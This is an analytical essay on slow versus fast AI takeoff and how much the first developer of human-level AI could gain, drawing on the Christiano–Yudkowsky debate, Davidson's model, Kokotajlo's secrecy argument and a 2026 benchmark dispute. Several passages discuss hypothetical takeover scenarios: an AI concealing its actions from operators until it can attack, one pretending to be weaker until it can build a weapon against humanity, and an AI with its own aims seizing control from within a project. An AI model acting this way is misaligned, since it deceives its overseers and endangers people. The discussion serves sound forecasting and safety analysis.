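# How a slow AI takeoff limits what the first developers can gain from their systems

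## The question and the terms it needs

Human-level AI is AI that can do roughly all the cognitive work people do. Several companies say they aim to build it, usually under the name artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they and their critics define in different ways. Researchers call the progress from somewhat weaker systems to human-level AI and beyond "takeoff". How takeoff unfolds matters a lot to the developer that gets through it first, because a powerful system's value to its owner depends on what everyone else has at the time.

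Suppose one developer builds human-level AI while everyone else is far behind. Other companies sell tools that help with parts of a job, no government owns anything comparable, and the economy runs much as it did five years earlier. Now suppose the developer builds the same system when several rivals are a few months behind. The rivals' systems already do most of the same work, businesses have reorganised around them, and security agencies have had time to learn what such systems can do. The developer could do far more with its system in the first case. It is harder to say how much it could still gain in the second, and the answer depends on the meaning of some terms that people in this debate use loosely.

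### Slow and fast takeoff

In a fast takeoff, earlier systems matter little, and then one system becomes far more capable in a short time. In a slow takeoff, systems slightly weaker than human-level AI transform the economy before human-level AI arrives. A slow takeoff makes it likely that the first developer of human-level AI will have close rivals, but doesn't guarantee it, since that developer might also own the slightly weaker systems.

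In "slow takeoff," the word "slow" refers to what already exists when human-level AI arrives. The word misleads many newcomers, because a slow takeoff could still bring faster growth than any in economic history. According to Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022), world output now doubles about every 25 years, which is just under 3% growth a year. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano counts a takeoff as slow if output doubles within four years (about 19% a year) before it ever doubles within one.

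Tom Davidson estimated the pace of takeoff in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023), written as part of his work for the funder Open Philanthropy. He measured takeoff as the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, and AI that could readily automate all of them. Assuming the latter arrives by 2100, he gave takeoff about a 25% chance of lasting less than a year, 50% of lasting less than three years and 80% of lasting less than ten. He warned that these probabilities were not robust. Even in scenarios where progress is continuous, with no sudden jump, he put about 15% on a takeoff of under a year.

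A gradual takeoff may also begin and end sooner. In *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* (2024), the blogger Raemon recalled having long assumed that "slow" meant more calendar time, but now weakly expected the opposite. In Davidson's model, weaker systems, if they are useful, can do part of the research that leads to stronger ones, which would make human-level AI arrive sooner.

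Davidson also separated the growth of AI's abilities from the growth of its effects on the world, and expected the effects to lag. He guessed that, if developers make their systems do what people intend, the rise in ability would take roughly three years, but actual use would take about ten to spread from 20% of economic tasks to more than 95%. Businesses take time to adopt new technology, workers resist being replaced, and people hesitate to hand decisions to machines. So a developer could own human-level AI for years before most of the economy ran on it, which affects how much money the developer could make and how soon.

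### Power, profit and freedom to choose

People who argue about the rewards of being first often have different rewards in mind. One is power over events, the ability to bring about outcomes that others would prevent if they could. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom called the extreme form of this a decisive strategic advantage, which he defined as technological and other advantages large enough to achieve complete world domination. A company that could disable a rival's data centres at will would be very powerful but still fall far short of that.

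Profit is separate from power, since a developer can earn a lot of money with almost no power. Another possible gain is the freedom to decide when and how to release a system. A developer has this freedom to the extent that it can delay release, serve only some customers, or disable some of the system's abilities without a competitor making that decision pointless.

Suppose a company has a system that can run an accountancy practice from end to end, and its nearest rival will have an equivalent in five months. The company sells access at once and earns billions. It gains almost no power, because the governments and firms that might oppose it have systems nearly as good and also buy access to the company's. It also has little freedom to delay, because it will lose customers to the rival if it holds the product back for more than five months. If its staff discovered a dangerous flaw that took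 eight months to fix, and it withheld the product until then, customers would use the rival's system for the last three.

The pattern depends on who owns the system. A state laboratory that keeps such a system for military planning earns nothing from it but may gain power. A developer with patient backers and a two-year lead can keep its system off the market for a year while it tests, and during that year it has freedom but no revenue or dominance. Davidson raised the possibility that a laboratory might prefer to use its best system for its own AI research rather than sell it, giving up present profit for a larger lead.

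OpenAI made a choice of this sort in September 2026 with its model GPT-6 Astra. It had slowed the release to add safety testing, and it reserved the model's strongest hacking abilities for a small group of trusted testers, as Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). It then sold access to the model's other abilities to subscribers and businesses. OpenAI had some freedom over the release, but how much depended on how soon anyone else could offer the same thing.

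### Leads in time and leads in capability

A lead in time is the number of months until a rival matches what the leader has now. A lead in capability is the difference between their systems on the same day. The same lead in time can mean very different leads in capability in different years, because the pace of progress changes.

Davidson measured training runs in effective compute, the amount of computation used to train a system, adjusted upwards for better algorithms. He expected the effective compute of the largest training runs to grow probably more than fivefold a year, and possibly a hundredfold, between AI that can do 20% of tasks and AI that can do all of them. If it grows by a factor *g* each year and a rival follows the same path *t* years behind, the leader's effective compute at any time is *g* to the power *t* times the rival's. A six-month lead therefore gives the leader about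 2.2 times as much effective compute when *g* is 5, and 10 times as much when *g* is 100.

Davidson also guesses that going from 20% of tasks to 100% takes 10,000 times more effective compute, or four tenfold increases. This gives a rough sense of what a lead is worth, though a system with ten times the effective compute isn't ten times as good. When the leader finishes, a rival six months behind would have covered about 91% of the distance, counted in tenfold increases, at the slower rate of growth and 75% at the faster one. If we assume, for illustration, that the share of tasks rose evenly over that distance, the rival's system could do about 93% of cognitive tasks in the slower case and 80% in the faster one. The rival is a close competitor in the slower case, but in the faster one it still needs people for a fifth of the work, which might include tasks that delay the rest.

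Faster progress can also help the follower. If the leader's advantage in capability stays fixed, its lead in time shrinks as progress speeds up. A tenfold gap in effective compute takes about 17 months to close if compute grows fivefold a year, but only six months if it grows a hundredfold. Knowing that a company is "six months ahead" is therefore of little use in judging what it can do with its position, unless one also knows how fast the field is moving.

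### Why the first human-level AI may have no date

All of this assumes we can tell when a developer has reached human level. That may be impossible, even in hindsight, because AI systems' strengths and weaknesses don't match those of humans. Davidson noted that people may already have automated more than 80% of the cognitive tasks that workers performed in 1700, mostly in farming, without coming close to building a machine that could do the rest. AI could likewise use its particular advantages (huge amounts of training data, speed, memory) to take over a large share of today's tasks, but remain unable to do the others for some time.

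Recent models have been uneven in this way. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI said it was puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol scored poorly on a set of simple games even though it had solved a long-standing open problem in mathematics.

Those games became the subject of a public dispute when OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. They make up ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that tests how efficiently AI systems learn. The games are abstract and turn-based, and they come without instructions, so a player has to explore, work out the goal and then plan. Humans can solve all of them. In its launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI claimed that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score". At the press briefing, Greg Brockman, the company's president, said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI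 and left users to judge whether Astra qualified. He ended with "Welcome to the AGI era."

The foundation's own account, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, gives Astra two scores, 62.7% and 99.9%. Each comes from a different harness, the software that shows a model each state of the game and passes back its moves. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's Standard harness, which is the same for every company's model and lets the model keep only the notes it chooses to write. It scored 99.9% with a harness that preserves the model's hidden reasoning between turns and compresses long sessions, using features that OpenAI designed for its models. OpenAI said in a footnote that its settings better match real-world performance and do not specifically target the benchmark. That is a reasonable defence of the 99.9% as a measure of what customers can get, but it does not make the score comparable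 with older ones. Many outlets, including TNW, set the 99.9% beside 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that Sol's figure came from the Standard harness. On that harness, the scores are 62.7% for Astra and 7.8% for Sol, which is still an enormous jump.

ARC Prize gave Astra considerable credit but wrote, "we are not claiming that it is AGI". With the second harness, Astra needed fewer moves than the median human player on 96% of levels, and the foundation had expected that kind of efficiency to remain a difference between people and machines. But it defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and its games have fixed rules and definite goals, which the outside world mostly lacks.

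Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the industry's claims, made a similar objection on the day of the launch. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), he called the result impressive but not proof of AGI, and predicted "loads of problems with open-ended real world tasks". He expected the model to do best where a computer can check the answer, and thought the main unknown was how robust its abilities were. He labelled the post very tentative.

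The launch figures give his prediction some support. In OpenAI's table, Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, but 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of multistep business workflows. No other listed model did better on AutomationBench, so the score shows a weakness relative to people more than to competitors. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests into one number, Astra scored about 61 in the version used at launch, level with its predecessor and behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 65.7. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reported that Astra had also dropped in the rankings on a test of workplace tasks from 44 occupations.

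The parties mean different things by AGI, so more testing will not settle the matter. OpenAI's charter defines it as "autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The AI evaluation researcher Rebecca Johnson observed in Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, that what counts as valuable depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward. A system could meet OpenAI's definition and fail ARC Prize's, or the reverse. In *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, the consultancy Forrester objected that several of the ten requirements Marcus uses, drawn from a bet of his, describe something closer to superintelligence. Forrester has a point if ordinary people would fail them too, because such a test cannot show whether a system has reached human level.

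Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, has given different dates for the arrival of AGI. In March 2026 he said that it had been achieved, using a podcaster's definition that involved building a company worth a billion dollars. In August, according to TechSpot, he called the milestone senseless and said that AGI had already arrived for certain tasks. In September he said that it had arrived with Astra. Nvidia sells the chips that such models need, so his statements would be weak evidence even if they were consistent. Brockman, who has inside knowledge of the model, was hardly more exact. In a post that Business Today quoted in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026), he wrote that the AGI era might have begun with "this model, the last one, or the next one".

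If informed people can disagree by half a year or more about when a system reached human level, and the leading developer's rivals are only a few months behind, they can also disagree about which company got there first. In early September 2026, OpenAI led on the ARC-AGI-3 games and Anthropic led on the combined index. A developer in that position has no clear date on which it alone has human-level AI, and it has to gain any benefit of being first while others have systems that are better than its own at some things.

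## Christiano's 2018 argument that the first human-level AI will have near rivals

In 2008, years before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, the economist Robin Hanson and the writer and researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky debated on a blog whether the leading AI project would have close rivals. Scott Alexander retells the debate in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. Hanson thought AI would change the world the way the Industrial Revolution did. He expected many people to invent and improve many technologies over decades, building on each other's work, so that nobody could name the day the change happened. Yudkowsky thought that once researchers built something human-like, more computing power and the system's own contributions would make it superintelligent within a few hours to a few years.

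How much the leader gains depends heavily on how AI grows. If it grows as industry did, each project buys or copies most of what it needs from others, and others buy or copy most of what it invents, so no project gets far ahead of the economy it trades with. If a system can improve itself fast enough, its owner can stop trading with others and may outgrow the rest of the world.

Hanson expected the first human-level AIs to be copies of human brains running on computers. Machine learning has advanced much faster than brain copying, which makes his version of the argument less relevant. In 2018 Paul Christiano revived the gradual view for machine learning in his essay *Takeoff speeds*. According to Alexander, Christiano still saw about a one in three chance of a fast takeoff in 2022. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) contains the objections Yudkowsky wrote in September 2021 and the long online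 chat that followed.

### Why a weaker version should come first

Christiano starts from two premises. The first is that a slightly worse version of a technology is easier to build than the full version, so someone will build it first. The second is that the slightly worse version will have almost as large an effect. If both hold, weaker systems will have transformed the world by the time human-level AI arrives, and whoever builds human-level AI will face many others who already own, use and understand AI that is nearly as good.

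The first premise concerns investors as much as engineers. Christiano argues that if a company can raise some sum to train a system that could take over the world, then six months earlier someone could almost certainly have profited by raising half as much to train a system that could merely transform the world, because "they would then get 6 months of absurd profits". Similarly, he argues that if the finished system would give its owner a decisive strategic advantage, someone could have spent less, earlier, to gain a large military advantage and used it to take the owner's assets.

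This produces many rivals only if many people see the opportunity and have the money to pursue it, as Christiano expected they would. In the 2021 chat he guessed that the world spent roughly $10 billion a year on AI research and $100 billion on hardware research, and he imagined trillions by the time AI was automating its own development. Google made up about 1% of the American economy, and he pictured Google and its peers at 10% to 20%. A newcomer can surprise a field where a few people work part-time, but would find it much harder to surprise an industry of that size.

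In Christiano's argument, a leading developer can still make enormous profits, even with a system that is surpassed later that year. But competition limits how long those profits last, because the prospect of earning them also attracts the next developer.

Christiano based the second premise mainly on the history of technology, where he thought the pattern held well, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception. He also expected AI in particular to fit the pattern, because developers try to make their systems useful at every stage and so have little reason to leave an easy, very valuable improvement until the end.

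Christiano calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year. He also expected an eight-year doubling before a two-year one. The four-year test is easier to pass than it sounds. Suppose the world economy grows by 3%, 8%, 20% and 50% in four successive years, then doubles in the fifth. Output has roughly doubled over the first four years, so the takeoff counts as slow, even though the world went from ordinary growth to a one-year doubling within five years. If growth in the first four years were instead 3%, 3%, 10% and 30%, output would have risen by only about half, and the takeoff would count as fast. AI Impacts, a research group, uses older terms from Bostrom, in which a fast takeoff lasts minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. Both examples would be moderate in those terms.

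Christiano compares a 12-month lead in a slow takeoff with getting airplanes 30 years early. He does not rule out a decisive strategic advantage, but says it would be about as hard to get as it would be with that lead in airplanes.

Growth rates may roughly explain the 30-year figure. World output now takes about 25 years to double, so once it doubles in a single year, that year brings as much growth as 25 years do today. When it doubles in four years, one year brings only about six years' worth. The airplane comparison therefore fits the end of a takeoff better than its beginning. A country that had airplanes 30 years early could do a great deal with them, but it is far-fetched that nobody else would work out how to build one in that time.

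Many people who cite Christiano make a stronger claim than he did. Kokotajlo (2019) paraphrased Christiano's argument in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* before disputing it. In this paraphrase, there will always be other projects only slightly less powerful than the leader, and coalitions will form to offset the leader's advantage, so nobody should expect any one project to dominate. "Always" goes well beyond Christiano's two premises, which make a long lead unlikely but not impossible.

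### Similar technology, different results

Yudkowsky mainly objected to the inference that nearly the same technology would have nearly the same effect. An earlier system might contain 19 of the 20 key ideas in a later one without having 95% of its ability, and even 95% of the ability might not bring 10% of the impact. Nobody launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin that used 95% of the ideas and carried a tenth of the transactions. Researchers had an almost critical nuclear pile only about an hour before they had the first critical one. The Wright brothers' earlier prototypes were not airplanes that flew 80% slower.

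Christiano answered that his claim was about what an earlier system could do, and that he had no strong view about how much of the technology it would contain. If the decisive system can improve itself to superintelligence in a day, he said, then years earlier there was a system that could do it in a month, and that system would have reached superintelligence first.

Christiano also thought that sudden jumps happen where few people have invested. Yudkowsky kept returning to AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program that beat the best human Go players and was far stronger than earlier programs. Christiano attributed the jump to Go software moving from individual programmers to a large laboratory, which he said can happen only once in a field. In a follow-up discussion a few days later, which Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky published, Christiano said Yudkowsky was still overestimating the jump. He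 asked Yudkowsky to picture a graph of chess programs over time and say whether neural networks caused a noticeable jump.

Yudkowsky replied that heavy spending on a field doesn't guarantee heavy spending on the right part of it. People had already invested in all kinds of travelling machines when the Wright brothers flew, and armies had spent vastly more on other weapons than on the first atomic bomb. He borrowed the investor Peter Thiel's notion of a "secret", something that people could know but few do. If building human-level AI depends on a secret, one company might spend $1 billion on the right approach before anyone else has spent $100 million. Christiano's argument works only if there is no such secret, which Yudkowsky saw no reason to assume in advance.

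This objection is serious because, if it is right, the near rivals may not exist at all. So far the leading companies seem to have been working on much the same things. OpenAI and Anthropic each led on a major measure in early September 2026, which would be odd if either had a large secret that the other lacked. The next important idea could change that, and outsiders might not hear of it.

Yudkowsky's Bitcoin example supports a different conclusion from his own, as does his remark that no earlier company had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and now has a tenth of Amazon's market value. Competitors could see how Amazon's website worked, and anyone can copy Bitcoin's code. Amazon and Bitcoin stayed ahead largely because customers and traders prefer to be where others already are. If AI also rewards the company with the most users, a developer could collect most of the income even when rivals have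 nearly the same technology. Neither man was asking how much a leading developer could earn.

In a discussion with Yudkowsky, Christiano said that once companies are investing hundreds of billions of dollars, it is hard for one of them to pull ahead. Yudkowsky asked how Nvidia could then sell its graphics chips at what Christiano had called a tenfold markup. Christiano thought Nvidia's lead had lasted because it had not sold many chips, so competitors had little to gain from catching up. He predicted that the markup would erode and that Nvidia would fall relative to other companies exposed to AI. He admitted that he had lost a similar bet over the previous year, when Nvidia's shares rose 70% and those of the other semiconductor companies he had bought rose 50%.

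Nvidia's rivals soon had a great deal to gain from catching up, but five years later Nvidia was still the dominant seller of AI chips. Yudkowsky also mentioned TSMC, the Taiwanese maker of the most advanced chips, and Intel before it, as companies that stayed ahead while competitors spent billions. Chips differ from AI models, since a new factory takes years to build and customers write software for one company's hardware. But these cases show that heavy investment by rivals does not reliably reduce a company's lead.

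### When a small difference is enough

Some abilities are worth little until they are complete. Yudkowsky's example was an AI inclined to act against its operators. If it can hide only 95% of what it does, it will not act, because the operators would catch it. An improvement of a few percentage points, enough to hide everything, might then lead it to attack.

Alexander worked through a version of this in which an AI has an IQ of 200, doubles it every six months, and needs an IQ of 800 to build a weapon that would destroy humanity. Its best plan is to pretend to be weaker for a year. Progress would be as smooth as Christiano said, but outsiders would see only slower economic growth than the AI could produce, followed by a sudden catastrophe.

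Christiano's essay argued that AI would be mediocre at improving AI before it was great at it, so the speed-up would begin earlier and build gradually. Yudkowsky answered with the example of a nuclear chain reaction. If each generation of neutrons is 0.999 times the size of the last, the reaction dies out. If each is 1.001 times the size of the last, the number of neutrons grows about 22,000-fold over 10,000 generations.

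Christiano did not take up the case of concealment in the chat. His general answer was that he would happily apply his view to benchmarks, the number of jobs AI does, how much people pay for it, or any other measure Yudkowsky proposed if those were the wrong ones. Alexander quotes comments in which readers of the debate tested this view on language models. Matthew Barnett noted that OpenAI's GPT models had mostly continued an existing trend on a standard measure of how well a model predicts text. The writer Gwern answered that the measure had not shown in advance which abilities would appear at which score. A model's score could improve by the same amount each year, and the model could still go from useless to useful in a single year.

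Christiano has the stronger argument about profit. A developer sells to thousands of kinds of customers, and each kind has its own threshold for when the system is good enough. An accountant may tolerate far fewer errors than a novelist would. Even if each threshold is sharp, the system reaches them at different times, so total income rises fairly smoothly.

Power may depend on a single threshold. Suppose a developer's system can break into a rival's data centres without detection, while the rival's system gets caught one time in twenty. The two would score almost the same on most tests, but only the first developer could expect to get away with an attack. A lead of a few months might matter a great deal if the leader passed that threshold before its rival did. The advantage would be short-lived unless the developer used it, and the rival might have defences that don't depend on how good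 its own system is at attacking.

Concealment also matters less for the leading developer's gains than Yudkowsky's use of it might suggest, because an AI that hides its actions from its operators is not working for them. If that AI wins, the company that built it gains nothing, however far ahead it was.

### Chimpanzees and people

Yudkowsky argued that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the machinery of the human brain but far less than 10% of humanity's effect on the world. If AI follows the same pattern, developers could spend years with systems of limited use and then make one modest change that produces something far more capable.

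Christiano admitted that the comparison between chimpanzees and humans was awkward for his argument but thought it a weak one. Evolution was selecting chimpanzees for survival and reproduction in surroundings where doing science or improving tools brought little benefit. An easy improvement in those abilities therefore went unmade, whereas AI developers are deliberately looking for such improvements. Alexander compared evolution to a company that makes brilliant products for years without a sales department. Its sales shoot up when it finally opens one, but few companies would go that long without noticing they needed one.

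Yudkowsky's answer was that evolution hadn't been selecting humans for science either. Brains that developed for chipping handaxes and outwitting other people turned out to be general enough to build nuclear reactors. He concluded that at least one small change can make a mind much more widely capable, whatever is being selected for. A comment in the online discussion *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals) that would make them much better at accumulating culture?* accepts that simple changes probably did exist for chimpanzees, but places the disagreement in whether people would fail to find similar changes in their own AI systems.

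Many developers are looking for very valuable changes at once, with strong reasons to do so, so such a change is unlikely to stay hidden for decades, though they may not all find it in the same month. Alexander, who came to think that the comparison with human evolution deserved little weight, also estimated how long a jump like the one from chimpanzees to humans would take in AI. Humans and chimpanzees separated about 7 million years ago, out of some 500 million years since complex animals appeared. The same share of the history of AI research, which began in 1955, is about a year. The comparison is forced, as he said, but even in a jump that took a year, a rival three months behind would be most of the way through when the leader finished.

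The simplicity of the change also limits what its discoverer can gain. If evolution turned something like a chimpanzee into a human by adding a modest number of genes, the equivalent in software might be a short piece of code or a new way of training. A rival that learned of it could copy it quickly, so the lead would last only as long as the discoverer kept it secret. Kokotajlo's 2019 reply to the near-rivals view depends on the possibility of such secrecy.

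### Useful systems that nobody may use

Yudkowsky also doubted that weaker AI would show up in economic output, because governments would stop people from using it. He said that scientists can already design a vaccine in a day, and that the rest of the time is spent getting permission to sell it. Perfect machine translation, he argued, would not remove the legal barriers to trade and migration. He thought a company close to building a world-ending AI could use the same technology to build a self-driving car, but that the world would end a few years before regulators approved the car.

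Christiano said AI could help people make solar panels, robots, semiconductors, mining equipment, power lines, and the contents of data centres. He thought some governments would refuse to allow much of this, but that it was unlikely all of them would. Yudkowsky argued that governments can all make the same mistake without coordinating. His example was that no developed country has open borders, despite the gains he thinks they would bring.

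Regulation makes the four-year doubling less likely, but it has less effect on how many rivals the leader will have. For example, a ban on driverless cars does not stop five companies from building software that can drive. The leader could therefore reach human-level AI while the world still looks ordinary, and four competitors could be a few months behind, with their best products also waiting for approval.

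But regulation could also reduce the number of rivals by removing the reason to invest. Christiano's chain of developers depends on each one expecting large profits from a system slightly worse than the next. If governments keep the weaker systems off the market, those profits shrink, and the remaining companies will be those with owners willing to wait, who might well include states.

Yudkowsky also said that, even without regulation, several companies selling much the same coding tool may earn far less from it than it is worth to their customers, and that better technology may not narrow this gap much. If so, revenue understates what AI does for the economy, and competition from the near rivals in Christiano's argument would greatly reduce the leader's profit.

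### Three years from a fifth of the work to all of it

Davidson tried to replace the vague phrases "slightly worse" and "almost as large" with numbers in his 2023 model. He explained in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* that he assumed AI capabilities improve continuously as developers use more computation for training and find better algorithms. In the model, progress speeds up during takeoff because AI does more and more of the research.

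His central forecast was that AI would go from being able to do 20% of cognitive tasks to 100% in about three years, and that significantly superhuman systems would follow within another year. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares this to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but very steep.

These figures allow a rough estimate of how close a rival would be. If progress over the three years were even, a rival 12 months behind would be two-thirds of the way through takeoff when the leader finished, and its systems could do about 73% of cognitive tasks. That rival could compete in many markets but would still need people for more than a quarter of the work. If takeoff lasted only a year, the same rival would just be starting, with systems that could do 20% of the tasks. Davidson put the chance of an even shorter takeoff at about one in four, so even in a model built on continuous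 progress, a developer a year behind may not be a near rival.

The forecast's accuracy is hard to judge because nobody knows whether the three years have begun. Their start depends on what AI could readily do, not on what businesses have adopted, and there is no agreed list of cognitive tasks for testing this. Developers now use AI in much of their own research, which is consistent with the model's assumptions.

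The assumption that looks weakest today is that a single quantity, effective compute, can measure how capable a system is. Recent models' abilities are too uneven for that, and GPT-6 Astra's score on the ARC-AGI-3 games depended heavily on the harness, which can change without further training. Counting a better harness as a better algorithm would preserve Davidson's model but make effective compute hard to measure. Two companies with equal effective compute could also lead in different kinds of work, which a single scale would not show.

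### What growth figures can settle

By late 2026, world output had not come close to doubling within four years, let alone within one. Christiano's criterion is therefore undecided, and steady progress on AI benchmarks cannot settle it, because the criterion is about economic output.

Given these figures, the sooner someone expects AI to transform the economy, the harder it is for them to also expect a slow takeoff. Suppose growth in 2026 is close to its usual 3%, and output first doubles within a single year in 2030. For that to count as a slow takeoff, output would have had to double between the start of 2026 and the end of 2029, which requires average growth of about 25% a year in 2027, 2028 and 2029. Such a jump in growth is possible in Christiano's picture, but it would be very abrupt.

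Christiano said in 2021 that if an AI were rebuilding the solar system by 2025, important assumptions behind his forecast would have failed. He also said his view would move towards Yudkowsky's if total spending on AI research jumped from $100 billion to $1 trillion within a year, because an industry growing that fast would not have had time to try all the obvious ideas.

The two men nearly agreed on an earlier sign. Christiano thought it very likely that world output would grow by 10% in some year before any catastrophe. World output has not yet grown that much in a year. Yudkowsky said that if it did, clearly because of AI and not as a rebound from a pandemic, that would sound much more like Christiano's forecast coming true.

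Christiano forecast that revenue from Codex, OpenAI's coding system, would start below $10 million a year and double annually. At that rate it would have reached at most about $320 million by 2026. AI coding tools now earn many times as much, so he underestimated the growth. But the growth, though fast, was not the sudden leap from almost nothing that would have counted against his view.

Kokotajlo has argued that people should not use economic output to define takeoff at all. He focuses instead on the point after which people can no longer change how AI turns out. This could come long before or long after growth accelerates, and he thinks before is more likely. A company might use AI to win over a government or disable a competitor without any visible effect on world output, in which case takeoff would not have begun by Christiano's criterion.

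Output is also a poor measure of very large improvements in only some goods. If a basket of goods costs $100 and AI makes half of it ten times cheaper while the rest stays the same, the basket now costs $55, so the same money buys about 1.8 times as much. If that half instead becomes 10,000 times cheaper, the basket costs just over $50 and the same money buys about twice as much. The measure is only slightly higher in the second case, even though the technology is a thousand times better in its own area.

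These objections are good reasons not to use the four-year doubling to judge whether the leader will have near rivals. Christiano meant the doubling to indicate a world in which many capable people already own and understand advanced AI. The evidence so far suggests that close rivals can appear without a transformed economy. In September 2026 OpenAI's president said he believed his company had reached AGI. Anthropic was then ahead of OpenAI on a combined index, and the world economy looked much as it had before. If he was right, Christiano correctly predicted near rivals but was wrong to expect that the economy would change first. If he was wrong, the economic changes may still come before AGI.

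How much AI has already changed the economy matters most if a developer tries to dominate others. In the world Christiano described, that developer would face industries and governments that had used nearly equal systems for years. If the economy has changed little, the main check on the developer may be a few rivals.

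## Kokotajlo's 2019 reply: a project that keeps its discoveries secret

Rivals can restrain the leading developer only if they stay close behind it. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked at OpenAI, argued in 2019 that they might not, even if takeoff is gradual. For the sake of argument, he accepted a claim he had heard Christiano make, that the future would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. He still put the chance at 30% or more that a single project, or a single AI, would at some point be able to gain a decisive strategic advantage.

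That was the chance that a project could take over the world, whether or not it chose to. He didn't expect a group of people to try, and worried more that an AI with its own aims would do it from inside the leading project. He also thought that a project in control of its AI might choose not to take over, and instead use its position to help the United Nations enforce a ban on unauthorised AGI projects.

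Early in 2021 Kokotajlo withdrew a central step of the argument. "My original argument was wrong," he wrote in his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage). The mistake is easy to make, and correcting it gives a fairly clear idea of how much a leader can gain from secrecy.

### A country 30 years ahead

Kokotajlo started from military history, applying the Elo scale from chess to countries at war. On that scale, a player rated 400 points above another wins about 90% of the time. He claimed that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest country would have outrated the entire world of 30 years earlier by at least 400 points. His example was the Germany of 1939 against the world of 1910.

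Most of his evidence concerned weapons. The best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860 because of iron-hulled steamships, and those ships were obsolete about a decade later. By "obsolete" he meant that one new ship could defeat all the old ones together. In a dogfight between aircraft built 30 years apart, only ammunition would limit how many older planes the newer ones could shoot down. He also thought that any great power of 1910 could have taken all of Africa, Asia and South America if the other great powers had not resisted. He said he was no historian but felt fairly confident.

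One reader objected that the German army of 1939 would have run out of fuel, because the industry of 1910 could not have supplied it. Kokotajlo answered that Germany would have conquered western Europe first and rebuilt its supplies there. The same reader brought up Afghanistan, where American forces had far better weapons than their opponents but the invasion still ended in political defeat. The examples of ships and aircraft are good evidence about battles but weaker evidence about world domination, which also takes soldiers, officials and supplies in every country.

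Unlike an AI company, a country also starts with an army, factories and taxpayers. Christiano raised the problem of size in a guest note for Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book. He estimated that a team with a $1 billion budget would need to become about 10,000 times more productive to outcompete the rest of the world. By the same reckoning, a company that spends $100 billion a year would need a hundredfold increase.

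Kokotajlo usually answers by citing the Spanish conquest of Mexico and Peru. In a comment on Grace's post, he wrote that the Spanish twice conquered empires of millions with a few hundred men. Others in the discussion pointed out that European diseases had killed much of the population and that large numbers of local rebels had joined the Spanish. He replied that an AI would find allies too, perhaps by advising one side in a war. This is a fair answer to the claim that a small group can never win. But a 30-year lead in technology would not give a company immunity to disease or an opposing empire full of discontented subjects.

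If history runs ten times faster, 30 years of progress takes three years, and if it runs a hundred times faster, it takes 0.3 years, or just under four months. So Kokotajlo concluded that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should be enough for a decisive strategic advantage. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes a hypothetical tenfold acceleration starting in 1925. The Manhattan Project would have begun in October 1926, and the first atomic bomb would have fallen on Hiroshima three months later.

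In that compressed history, people also build reactors and bombers ten times faster, but AI might speed up research a great deal and construction much less. A leader could then have weapon designs years ahead of its rivals' but few actual weapons. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) raises this doubt because progress in robotics has been comparatively slow. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) adds that if AI spreads gradually through economies, as industrial technology did, the state leading its development will not necessarily gain a decisive military advantage.

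### How a small project could pull ahead

People told Kokotajlo that a project could pull ahead only if it innovated faster than the rest of the world combined. He answered with a toy model in which each project publishes or hides each of its innovations, and can use everything that others publish plus whatever it has hidden. The project with the most hidden innovations therefore leads, even if it makes only a small share of the total.

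Kokotajlo gave no numbers, so the ones here are only an illustration. Suppose the rest of the world publishes 100 innovations a month, while project A makes 12 and project B makes 10, and both keep theirs secret. After a year A can use 1,344 innovations, 1,200 public ones and 144 of its own, and B can use 1,320. A is ahead of everyone although it made less than a tenth of the year's innovations, and its lead over B grows by two every month.

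Now suppose that 10% of hidden innovations leak each month. A still adds two more innovations a month than B, but leaks shrink the gap between them by a tenth. At a gap of 20, leaks would remove two innovations a month, cancelling A's monthly gain on B, so the gap can never exceed 20. At a leak rate of 1%, the limit would be 200. Halving the leak rate would double the limit, as would doubling A's monthly gain on B.

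Kokotajlo's claim that leaks would not speed up along with research is therefore important. He expected people, companies, governments and the internet to work much as they do now, so spies would steal only a little more each year than they do today. If research runs ten times faster and the leak rate stays at 10% a month, the limit on A's lead rises from 20 innovations to 200. He said he was not particularly confident in this prediction, since AI might make spying easier or harder.

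Kokotajlo also thought that a leading project could live on funds from investors, a parent company or a government for about five years, which would matter because a project that hides its innovations cannot sell them freely. He pointed to DeepMind, which in 2019 had never made a profit and was losing something like a billion dollars a year for its parent company. He saw no reason why the pressure to earn money should increase 10 to 100 times.

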